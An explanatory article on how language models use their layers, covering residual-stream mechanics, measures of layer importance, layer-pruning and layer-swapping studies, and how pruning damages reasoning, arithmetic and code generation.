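# How language models' use of their layers changes as the models grow

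## What is a layer, and how is its use measured?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all such models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers that share one design but have different learned weights. Every token passes through all the layers in order. Larger models usually have more layers. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model has 24 and the largest has 80, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Researchers want to know what the added layers do because each one takes computing time and memory on every token, and is one more layer to examine when studying how a model works internally.

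### One token's path through the stack

Take the prompt "The capital of France is" and follow its last token, "is", through Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The token starts as an embedding, a learned list of 3,584 numbers. This vector is its first hidden state, h₀. Each of the 28 layers then adds two vectors to it. The first comes from the attention block, the only place where information moves between tokens, so that "is" can pick up something from "France". The second comes from the feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. For layer l the steps are:

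aₗ = Attention(Norm(hₗ₋₁))

uₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ

mₗ = MLP(Norm(uₗ))

hₗ = uₗ + mₗ

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives these equations, with slightly different numbering, for the Llama and Qwen models it analyses. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) does the same for Qwen2.5.

Norm is usually RMSNorm, which divides every value in a vector by the vector's root mean square (a learned rescaling normally follows). The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13). A block therefore responds to the direction of the hidden state and hardly at all to its length.

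Because normalisation happens on the way into each block, the design goes by the name pre-norm. The running sum itself stays as it is. No layer replaces it, and each can only add to it, so after n layers the final hidden state is the embedding plus every output along the way:

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, an idea that Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced. After the last layer, the model normalises hₙ once more and multiplies it by an output matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for each of the roughly 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, ideally with the highest for "Paris".

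A layer's contribution to the sum is the hidden state after it minus the hidden state before it. What layer 20 adds depends on everything that layers 1 to 19 added, so removing one layer's contribution also changes the contributions of the layers that follow. The stream also tends to grow in magnitude from layer to layer, so a late layer needs a larger output than an early one to change the stream's direction by the same angle.

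Some of the largest open models of 2026 have given up the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a stream several times wider than the layers' own inputs, which one can picture as a matrix X with a few parallel rows. Its update is

Xₗ = BₗXₗ₋₁ + CₗFₗ(AₗXₗ₋₁)

where F is the block, A combines the rows into one input for it, C spreads its output back over the rows, and B mixes the rows with one another. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, instead connects each layer to earlier ones through attention scores that set how much each contributes, as Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, explains. Subtracting "before" from "after" no longer isolates a layer's output in DeepSeek-V4, because the difference also contains the remixing by B. Csordás and colleagues and Hu and colleagues measured plain pre-norm models, and their formulas would need adapting first.

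### Depth, width and relative depth

Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of values in a hidden state. The table gives both for some of the models researchers study most and for two large models of 2026. The Llama figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The last two rows come from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, and the model card of *Kimi K3*. The Qwen report lists attention heads but not widths, so the Qwen widths in the table are the number of heads times 128 values per head, the figure that *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing, gives for the 7B and 32B models.

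| Model | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 1,536 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 3,584 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5,120 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 5,120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 8,192 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 61 | 6,144 |
| Kimi K3 2.8T | 93 | 7,168 |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds many alternative feed-forward blocks and uses only a few of them for any one token. This lets developers add parameters without adding layers, which is why a 375-billion-parameter model has fewer layers than Llama 3.1 70B. Even among ordinary models, larger ones don't always have more layers. For example, Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers, while Qwen2.5 7B has 28.

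Researchers compare layers across models with different numbers of layers by using relative depth, a layer's position divided by the total. Layer 14 of 28 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Layer counts for the same model can differ by one between papers because some count the embedding as a layer. For example, *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 29 layers for Qwen2-7B, which has 28.

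Depth and width usually grow together. Llama 3.1 70B has two and a half times as many layers as Llama 3.1 8B and is twice as wide. Small research models are scaled in the same way. One series in *ArchSpace* (2026), a paper about recording architecture experiments, runs from 8 layers and a width of 512 to 32 layers and a width of 2,048, with 64 units of width per layer at every step. If the largest model in such a series behaves differently from the smallest, we can't tell from the series whether depth or width is responsible.

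A few pairs of models come closer to a controlled comparison. Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B have the same number of layers, so depth cannot explain the differences between them. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B have the same width and different depths, but the larger model also has larger layers. Dividing parameters by layers gives about 0.3 billion per layer for the 14B model and 0.5 billion for the 32B. The 3.7B, 7B and 32B K2-Horizon models were all trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, but both the number of layers (36 to 64) and the width (4,096 to 5,120) increase between 7B and 32B.

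Deeper models tend to perform better. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models from a public leaderboard and found that depth predicted scores even after they controlled for other factors related to scale. One reason to expect this is that a transformer has no loops, so its layers limit how many steps it can take in sequence on one token. More layers allow longer chains of steps, each building on the last.

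Csordás and colleagues frame the central question as whether deeper models combine features into computations that shallow models cannot perform, or spread the same kind of computation over more layers. If a 64-layer model does the work of a 28-layer model in smaller steps, its layer 32 should resemble the smaller model's layer 14, and each of its layers should change the residual stream less. If it computes something new, some of its later layers should hold results with no counterpart in the smaller model. Telling these possibilities apart requires measuring what a layer does, and each available measure misses something.

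### Measures of what a layer does

The measure that takes the least computation is the relative size of an update, which is the length of the vector a layer adds divided by the length of the stream it is added to. If the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1), the update's relative size is 0.1.

A second measure is the angle between the hidden states before and after the layer. In the example, the stream turns from (10, 0) to (10, 1), an angle of just under 6 degrees. Papers usually report the cosine of the angle, here 0.995, where 1 means no turn. If the layer had added (5, 0) instead, the relative size would have been 0.5 and the angle zero. *PCC* (2026), a paper on removing layers, criticizes cosine distance for capturing direction but ignoring magnitude.

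Csordás and colleagues also measure a different cosine, between the update and the stream it is added to. They interpret a value near zero as writing a new feature, a negative value as erasing an existing one, and a positive value as strengthening it. Hu and colleagues use the layer where this cosine turns from negative to positive as one estimate of effective depth, the point where a model stops building features and starts refining its prediction. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation is rough. Models probably store many features in overlapping directions, and if a layer strengthens an old feature while writing a new one, the cosine will reflect only the strengthening.

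All of these describe how much a layer moves the stream, but a layer that barely moves it can still matter greatly to accuracy. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) found that layer 16 of OLMo, an open model, hardly turns the hidden state, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. The paper also proves that for any angle score above zero, however small, one can construct a transformer in which the layer with that score turns the stream the least, yet removing that layer reduces accuracy from perfect to zero. The construction relies on later layers amplifying a slight change.

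We can learn little about ordinary models from a constructed worst case, so the measurements on trained models matter more. Across the middle layers, the correlation between the angle score and the accuracy actually lost had a strength of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. The angle is therefore some evidence of a layer's importance, but only weak evidence in Mistral and OLMo.

The logit lens estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to that layer's hidden state to get next-token probabilities. Researchers then compare these with the model's real output, for instance by counting how many of the top five tokens match. If two of the five match at layer 20, the overlap is 0.4. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) traces the technique to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist,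 and describes a 2023 refinement, the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer.

A good match means that the hidden state already points towards the final answer in the form the output matrix uses, but a poor match is ambiguous because the answer may be present in another form that later layers convert. Summary numbers based on the lens can also vary widely between datasets. For one 1.5B model, a lens-based threshold that Hu and colleagues used fell at layer 20 on a language-understanding dataset, layer 24 on competition mathematics and layer 1 on grade-school mathematics. They describe their lens measures as somewhat unstable.

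Unlike the measures so far, skipping a layer interferes with the model. The experimenter passes the hidden state around the layer unchanged, runs the remaining layers, and records how the output changes. Csordás and colleagues also record how each later layer's update changes. If that update had length 4 in the normal run and differs by a vector of length 1 after the skip, the relative change is 0.25. In another variant, they skip the layer only for earlier tokens and measure the changes only at later ones, to see whether the layer contributes to more than the current prediction.

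Removing a layer gives direct evidence of whether a trained model depends on it, but not of what the layer computes. If performance drops sharply, the layer may have done something essential, or later layers may only have received an input unlike any in training. If performance barely drops, the layer may have done nothing useful, or other layers may have made up for its absence.

Activation patching is more targeted. An experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves one hidden state, such as the one for "France" at layer 10. The experimenter then runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", replacing the state for "Italy" at layer 10 with the saved one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the state at that position and layer carried the information that decided the answer. Causal tracing is a form of patching in which the experimenter scrambles the input, then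 restores single hidden states to see which ones bring back the right answer. Patching shows that a state influences the answer, but not whether it holds the answer itself or an intermediate signal that leads to it.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's hidden states. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain this information in a form the classifier can extract, but a probe can also succeed by memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual control, which assigns random labels to words and tests whether the probe learns those too.

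A probe can find information in a layer that the model doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects, and also found the reverse. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the parts of the image showing the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes found little information there.

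Language models show the first kind of mismatch too. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 9-billion-parameter model. They broke the hidden state at layer 20 into features, then deleted groups of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's own answer changed 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%.

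The gap between what a probe detects and what a model uses does not seem to close as models grow, at least up to 12 billion parameters. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined six Pythia models from 160M to 12B parameters at eight points in training. At every size, probes detected the target property almost perfectly from the first of those points. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, and in four of the other five it made the answers worse. The test used only a single push at a single layer, and a model could be using the same information along some other direction. The result is good evidence against using a probe's direction to control a model, but weaker evidence that the models ignore what the probe detects.

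## How many layers can be removed, and can larger models spare more?

The simplest way to learn whether a trained model needs all its layers is to delete some and test what remains. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) did this to seven open models in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. Meta's Llama-2 models kept most of their accuracy on a standard knowledge test until roughly half of their layers were removed, but other models failed much sooner.

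### Deleting a run of neighbouring layers

The method relies on the residual stream. If the stream points in nearly the same direction before and after a run of layers, then deleting the run gives the next layer almost the same input as before. Gromov and colleagues search for the best run in five steps:

1. Choose n, the number of layers to delete.
2. Run the intact model on sample texts and save the hidden state of each text's last token at every layer. The last token is the only one that can draw on the whole text.
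3. For every possible run of n layers, measure the angular distance between the state before the run, hₗ, and the state after it, hₗ₊ₙ. Average this over the texts.
4. Delete the run with the smallest average distance and pass hₗ straight to the layer that followed it.
5. If necessary, heal the model with a short round of training.

The angular distance is

d(hₗ, hₗ₊ₙ) = (1/π) · arccos( hₗ · hₗ₊ₙ / (‖hₗ‖ ‖hₗ₊ₙ‖) )

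where the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 for states that point the same way, 0.5 for states at right angles and 1 for opposite ones. In an 80-layer model with n = 10, there are 71 runs to compare. If h₅₀ and h₆₀ are the closest pair, layers 51 to 60 go, and layer 61 receives h₅₀.

Healing took 5,000 training steps on web text, with 164 million tokens for models of up to 7 billion parameters and 328 million for larger ones. Gromov and colleagues trained small added matrices rather than the original weights, so each experiment fitted on a single GPU.

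Their main test was MMLU, a set of four-option questions on academic and professional subjects, where guessing scores 25%. As they deleted more layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then fell abruptly to the guessing level. The table shows roughly what share of layers had been deleted when accuracy fell, and the last column converts that share into a number of layers.

| Models | Layers | Share removed at the fall | Layers removed at the fall |
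|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, 13B, 70B | 32, 40, 80 | 45–55% | 14–18, 18–22, 36–44 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 35% | 11 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 32 | 25% | 8 |
| Qwen 7B, 14B | 32, 40 | 20% | 6, 8 |

Removing 45% of the layers in an 80-layer model takes out 36 and leaves 44, which is more than the 32 in the intact Llama-2 7B. The largest model can therefore lose many layers, but its knowledge score still depends on more layers than the smallest model has.

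### Accuracy falls suddenly, but loss rises smoothly

Gromov and colleagues also measured loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Without healing, loss jumped to the level of random guessing at about the point where accuracy collapsed, but with healing it rose slowly and steadily through that point. For Llama-2 70B, this continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone. A healed model can therefore answer MMLU questions no better than chance and still predict ordinary text fairly well.

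Pruning also does some damage while accuracy is still flat, before the collapse. Accuracy measures only whether the right option gets the highest score. Suppose pruning lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.5, and the next-best option has 0.3. The answer still counts as correct, but the loss on it rises from about 0.1 to 0.7. This may explain why accuracy stays flat at first, but it does not explain why healing removes the jump in loss and leaves the sudden drop in accuracy. Gromov and colleagues list this as an open question.

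The finding that half the layers can be removed depends on the test. Results on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, were similar to those on MMLU, but performance on grade-school mathematics fell with any amount of pruning.

Gromov and colleagues also tried a cruder method on Llama-2 70B, deleting the deepest layers except the last one. Without healing, accuracy fell rapidly and loss rose after even a little pruning. With healing, the results nearly matched those of the angular-distance method. They conclude that healing mainly repairs the junction where the layers were removed and does not teach the model new knowledge. The same late layers can therefore appear essential or expendable, depending on whether the model is healed after pruning.

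### Scoring layers one at a time

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer separately. Their Block Influence score for layer l is

BIₗ = 1 − average of cos(hₗ₋₁, hₗ)

where the average runs over all tokens in a sample of text. A layer that turns the hidden state very little scores close to 0. They delete the layers with the lowest scores, which need not be neighbours, and do no healing. With a quarter of its layers gone, Llama-2 13B kept 92% of its average score on 13 benchmarks.

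Block Influence can badly underrate a layer's importance, as can the angle measures that Hinostroza and colleagues examined. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) found that the three layers with the lowest Block Influence in Llama-3.1-8B were all near the start of the network. Deleting them raised perplexity by 490%, while deleting three arbitrary layers raised it by 40%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

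Even a perfect measure of each layer's importance on its own would not show how many layers can be removed together. In GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, Garcia found that deleting one layer raised perplexity by about 5%, two by 12% and three by 22%, so the harm grew faster than the number of layers. A method that tested layers one at a time ranked layers 2 and 3 as the least important, but deleting both raised perplexity by 63%, presumably because each had compensated for the loss of the other when only one was removed.

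### Deleting and swapping single layers

Tests that delete one layer at a time are more useful for finding which parts of the network are fragile. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an early test of this kind, in which only the first layer was crucial and deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the test to four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted each layer in turn and, in a separate experiment, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They report that models kept 72% to 95% of their original next-token accuracy without retraining. The middle layers tolerated both changes, but deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model, and in some models swapping the last two layers was about as bad.

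In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. If layer 20 depended heavily on layer 19's output, it would fail if it ran first. The small effect of swapping suggests that neighbouring middle layers contribute to the residual stream partly independently, although Lad and colleagues say this needs further experiments.

They combine these results with other measurements into a hypothesis of four stages:

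1. **Detokenization.** Early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens and join pieces of words and names into units.
2. **Feature engineering.** Layers up to about the middle build up meaning. A probe that tests whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences is most accurate in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gives very uncertain predictions.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, many neurons raise the probability of particular tokens, and the predictions narrow. These neurons are most common about 85% of the way through.
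4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it.

Lad and colleagues plot the stages against relative depth, and the stages look broadly alike in models with 12 to 48 layers. If that holds, a deeper model uses more layers for each stage rather than adding new stages at the end. But the evidence is averaged over many tokens, so it could miss computations that occur only on rare or difficult ones.

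### Are the late layers the redundant ones?

Gromov and colleagues found that hidden states change least across the deeper layers, apart from the last, and Men and colleagues found most redundancy in the middle and later layers of two 7B models. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) studied larger models and concluded nearly the opposite, that the shallower layers are more redundant. They deleted each layer in turn from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which both have 80 layers, and measured perplexity on web text. Deleting one of the first few layers could push perplexity above 10,000, but after those, the harm from deleting a layer increased with depth. They saw the same pattern in models they had trained themselves, an ordinary pre-norm model and one with KEEL, their modified architecture.

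Part of the conflict arises because Chen and Wei did not use healing. Gromov and colleagues also saw loss rise quickly when they deleted the deepest layers of Llama-2 70B without healing. A late layer has few layers after it to compensate for its removal, so the disturbance reaches the output almost directly, and a little training may be enough to correct it.

The choice of test also matters. Perplexity is sensitive to small changes in the predicted probabilities, while multiple-choice accuracy changes only when the top answer does. A late layer that adjusts the model's confidence would therefore look important if measured by perplexity but useless if measured by accuracy. These two differences could account for much of the disagreement, but none of these studies ran both protocols on the same 70B model, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

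Garcia's main experiment shows that the test protocol can matter even when the measure of harm stays the same. It compares two ways of asking whether layers i and j are equivalent. In replacement, layer j's weights overwrite layer i's, so the model runs one layer twice and loses the other. In interchange, the two layers trade places and both still run. Garcia then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities p move, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical:

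replacement distance = max[ KL(p ‖ pᵢ←ⱼ), KL(p ‖ pⱼ←ᵢ) ]

interchange distance = KL(p ‖ pᵢ↔ⱼ)

Both distances are averages over a set of prompts. For one pair of neighbouring layers in Qwen3-8B, the interchange distance was 0.056 and the replacement distance 0.334. These layers are similar in that their order hardly matters, but different enough that neither can replace the other.

Garcia used each distance to select layers for deletion. The table gives the rise in perplexity after deleting three layers, without healing. SLEB, an existing method, measures the effect of deletions directly. The version here repeats those measurements after each deletion.

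| Selection method | Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange distance | +10% | +40% |
| Replacement distance | +48% | +39% |
| SLEB | +11% | +28% |
| Block Influence | +20% | +490% |
| Arbitrary layers | +17% | +40% |

In Qwen3-8B, interchange was far better than replacement, but its advantage depended on where the deleted layers were. Keeping the deletions within one group of similar middle layers gave the 10% figure, while spreading them out gave 15%, only slightly better than deleting arbitrary layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, interchange and replacement tied, and neither beat an arbitrary selection.

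A failed deletion is therefore less informative than a successful one. If a model stays accurate on a test after a method removes 30 of its layers, it did not need those layers for that test, whereas a method that ruins the model may have removed the wrong layers.

### Attention blocks are easier to remove than feed-forward blocks

Deleting a layer removes both its attention block and its feed-forward block, but the two are not equally important. Men and colleagues found that deleting only the attention block from the last layer of Llama-2 7B raised the model's perplexity from 7.60 to 7.65, while deleting only the feed-forward block raised it to 12.35.

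He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, tested this throughout the network. They scored attention blocks, feed-forward blocks and whole layers by how much each changed the direction of the residual stream, then deleted the lowest-scoring ones without retraining. Llama-2 13B averaged 68.2 on eight benchmarks. Deleting eight of its 40 layers reduced this to 60.7 and deleting eight feed-forward blocks reduced it to 61.9, but deleting eight attention blocks left it at 68.1. In Mistral 7B, deleting eight attention blocks lowered the average by half a point, while deleting eight feed-forward blocks lowered it by 17 points.

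The expendable attention blocks are mostly in the later layers. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) ranks the 80 attention blocks of Llama-3.1-70B in the order a similar method would delete them, and the first 39 are all in the second half of the network.

Models still need some of their attention blocks. When He and colleagues deleted 20 of the 32 in Llama-3 8B, its MMLU score fell from 65.5 to 23.0, below the score expected from random guessing.

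Attention seems to be redundant from early in training. In saved versions of MAP-Neo-7B, an open model, from different points in its training, He and colleagues found that the importance scores of attention blocks were low throughout, while those of feed-forward blocks gradually rose. A later version, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reports redundant attention even in models with random weights. Those models have no skill to lose, so redundancy here can only mean that attention barely changes the hidden states.

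The later version attributes this to three causes: attention concentrates on few tokens, the tokens' vectors have become so alike that mixing them changes little, and the attention outputs are small. If the effect is present before training, a low score for an attention block partly reflects the transformer's design and does not prove that training failed to make the block useful.

### Can larger models spare more?

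Larger models can usually lose more layers, partly because they have more to begin with. If an 80-layer model and a 32-layer model can each lose 45% of their layers, the first loses 36 and the second 14. It is therefore more informative to ask whether larger models can lose a larger share.

Gromov and colleagues observed that Llama-2 13B and 70B were broadly more robust to layer removal than smaller models. The difference was modest within Llama-2, where all three sizes collapsed once roughly 40% to 55% of their layers were removed. The collapse point varied more between families than between sizes. Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B each have 32 layers and nearly the same number of parameters, but Llama-2 collapsed at about 45% or more, Mistral at about 35% and Qwen at about 20%.

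Men and colleagues also compare models within the same family, as do He and colleagues. The table shows the share of its original average benchmark score that each model kept without healing.

| Study and models | Removed | Smaller model kept | Larger model kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and colleagues: Llama-2 7B and 13B | 27% and 25% of layers | 86% | 92% |
| Men and colleagues: Baichuan2 7B and 13B | 24% and 25% of layers | 85% | 87% |
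| He and colleagues: Llama-2 13B and 70B | 20% of layers | 89% | 74% |
| He and colleagues: Llama-2 13B and 70B | 20% of feed-forward blocks | 91% | 89% |
| He and colleagues: Llama-2 13B and 70B | 50% of attention blocks | 95% | 97% |
| He and colleagues: Llama-3 8B and 70B | 50% of attention blocks | 82% | 98% |

The larger model kept more of its performance in four of the six comparisons, but some of these differences are fragile. For Baichuan2, most of the gap comes from one summarisation benchmark, on which the pruned 7B model scored almost zero. Without that benchmark, the gap shrinks from 2.3 percentage points to 0.7. The two Baichuan2 models also represent the positions of tokens differently, so they differ in more than size. In Llama-2, pruning removed a slightly larger share of the layers from the 7B model than from the 13B.

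The 74% for Llama-2 70B is the clearest evidence against the idea that larger models can spare more layers. After losing 16 of its 80 layers, the model's MMLU score fell from 68.5 to 29.3, close to what guessing would give. Gromov and colleagues deleted about twice as many layers from the same model before its MMLU accuracy collapsed. Healing probably explains only a little of this gap, since it made a modest difference to their MMLU results.

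The way the layers were chosen is a more likely cause. He and colleagues scored layers individually, whereas Gromov and colleagues looked for a run of layers with similar states at both ends. Other deletions by He and colleagues support this explanation, because removing either 16 attention blocks or 16 feed-forward blocks from the 70B model left its MMLU score at 68.5 or above. The 74% therefore reflects the method more than what a 70B model can spare.

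The last row of the table is the strongest evidence that larger models can spare more layers. With half of their attention blocks removed, Llama-3 70B lost less than two points, while Llama-3 8B lost 12. With 40% removed, the 70B model had no measurable loss. The gap between the models is unlikely to be noise, but depth might not be the cause.

Gromov and colleagues suggest a rival explanation, that smaller models are often trained on more data for their size. Meta trained the Llama-2 models on about 2 trillion tokens each, or about 290 tokens per parameter for the 7B model and 29 for the 70B. It trained the Llama-3 models on about 15 trillion each, or roughly 1,900 per parameter for the 8B model and 210 for the 70B. If more training per parameter makes each layer contribute more, small models would have fewer layers to spare even if depth itself made no difference. Llama-3 8B is the smallest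 of the four models in the attention comparisons and has by far the most training per parameter, so it should do worst under either explanation.

Garcia's two 8B models allow a rough test of the overtraining explanation at nearly constant size. Qwen3-8B trained on about 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama-3.1-8B. As the explanation predicts, its layers were worse substitutes for one another. But contrary to the explanation, deleting three layers with the best selection method for each model raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity by only 10%, against 28% for Llama-3.1-8B. The two models differ in many other ways, so this result is only weak evidence against overtraining as a general explanation.

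Comparisons among smaller models are also inconclusive. In GPT-2, Garcia found that the replacement distance of the most similar pair of layers fell from 0.099 in the 12-layer model to 0.036 with 24 layers and 0.017 with 36, then levelled off at 0.020 with 48. The 36-layer model had 26 strongly similar neighbouring pairs, but the 48-layer model had only 10. BLOOM's 560M and 1.1B models both have 24 layers, and their distances were nearly the same, at 0.017 and 0.019. Depth may therefore matter more than width, but Garcia treats comparisons across models as exploratory because the test conditions varied.

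Training methods can also make layers easier to remove, whatever the model's size. *Don't Drop Dropout* describes how layer dropout, which skips random layers during training, makes a model more robust to losing layers later. Most developers of large models have stopped using dropout. Lad and colleagues could not tell whether the differences they saw between GPT-2 and Pythia came from dropout, the arrangement of attention and feed-forward blocks, or the number of layers. Separating these causes would require models of several depths trained with the same recipe and the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. The Llama families do not keep that ratio constant, because Meta trained the small and large models on about the same amount of text.

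## What do models lose when layers are removed?

Llama-2 70B keeps most of its MMLU accuracy until it has lost nearly half its layers, but the removed layers might do something that MMLU doesn't test. Gromov and colleagues considered whether the deeper layers might carry out complicated computations such as reasoning, or might matter whenever a model has to write many tokens before it answers.

To separate these, they ran three more tests on pruned versions of Llama-2 70B. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the model writes out its working and then an answer. In HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible of four endings to a short passage, which takes some common sense but no writing. In the third test, MMLU with a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before choosing an option.

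Any amount of pruning lowered scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag. The score on MMLU stayed fairly flat at first, with or without chain of thought, so having to write many tokens didn't by itself make the pruned model fail. Gromov and colleagues took these results as initial evidence that the deeper layers help with reasoning.

The chain-of-thought result is weak evidence, though, because the intact model scored only about 43% on this test when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with about 69% when it answered directly. If writing out the reasoning made the answers worse, good answers probably didn't depend much on it. Removing layers could do far more damage to a model that relies on its chain of thought.

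### Retraining restores multiple-choice scores better than written answers

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the damage retraining can repair. They removed about 25% of the layers from four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then trained each pruned model on the intact model's answers to tens of thousands of prompts. This worked better than training on the answers supplied with the prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of performance that the model kept on written tasks from 32% to 63%.

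The table shows what share of its original score each model kept after it lost the layers with the lowest Block Influence and was retrained on its own answers. The multiple-choice column averages seven tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The written column averages the four tests to its right. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ ask for short Python programs, and XSUM asks for summaries of news articles.

| Model | Multiple choice | Written | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM |
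|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 90.3% | 63.4% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 39.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.5% | 46.8% | 32.9% | 28.3% | 39.8% | 86.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1% | 42.1% | 39.5% | 50.9% | 71.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 85.9% | 45.5% | 25.9% | 38.9% | 29.8% | 87.6% |

These percentages make the multiple-choice results look somewhat better than they are, because a model can get some questions right by guessing. Llama's average accuracy on the seven tests fell from about 64% to 59%, and guessing would score about 32%. The model therefore kept roughly 84% of its advantage over guessing, still well above 63.4%.

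Removing fewer layers does less damage, but written performance has no flat region like the one in the MMLU results. Llama kept 86% of its written performance after losing two of its 32 layers, 80% after losing three and 70% after losing six.

Shrestha and colleagues then made it easier for the pruned models to recover on GSM8K. They trained all the weights on about 54,000 solutions that the intact models had written for GSM8K's training problems, then tested the pruned models on new problems of the same kind. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

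Other training methods produced higher scores. Llama reached 60.1% after training on general prompts instead of GSM8K problems. Mistral reached 28.5% when reinforcement learning on GSM8K followed the general training, but its score fell sharply as the reinforcement learning continued. The experiments show that recovery is hard with moderate amounts of data, but they do not establish how far a pruned model could recover with much more.

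Results from one public model suggest that removing layers can hurt math and coding ability, even after retraining. Nvidia made Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After Shrestha and colleagues trained it further with their own method, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K (math word problems) and 15.3% on MBPP+ (Python programming), about 49% and 34% of the original's scores.

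Minitron can't be compared cleanly with the other experiments because it lost twice the share of layers, and Nvidia chose those layers and the training data differently. The public version also lacks the later training in mathematics, coding and instruction following, after which its developers report better results. Even so, imitation training on 94 billion tokens did not restore this model's reasoning.

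### Pruning damages calculation and syntax

A pruned model could fail a word problem because it misunderstands the question, miscalculates or starts to ramble. In an example from Shrestha and colleagues, the model correctly worked out that a man had 32 chickens, each laying 6 eggs a day, but then gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192.

A test of calculation alone used 200 problems from an existing arithmetic dataset, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", all with single-digit answers. The model was correct if, for the first token after the prompt, it gave the right digit a higher probability than the other nine. It did not have to write out a solution, so it could not fail by losing track of a long one.

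Deleting a single layer near the middle of Llama substantially reduced accuracy. After pruning 25% of the layers, average accuracy across three model families was 29%, where guessing would score 10%. Retraining recovered only part of the loss, and Llama ended at about 50%, compared with 60% before pruning. In the Minitron case, pruning reduced accuracy from 58% to 13%, and the long retraining did not restore it.

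Pruning therefore damages the ability to calculate, as well as the ability to write a coherent solution. The intact Llama scored 60%, so even the full model often fails at this arithmetic when it has to answer immediately.

Pruned models show a similar loss of basic skills in code. They closed square brackets with round ones or used undefined variables. Deleting layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B, about four-fifths of the way through its 28 layers, made mismatched brackets sharply more common. Such errors persisted after retraining. On HumanEval+, the retrained Qwen wrote valid code fairly often, but many of those programs still gave wrong results.

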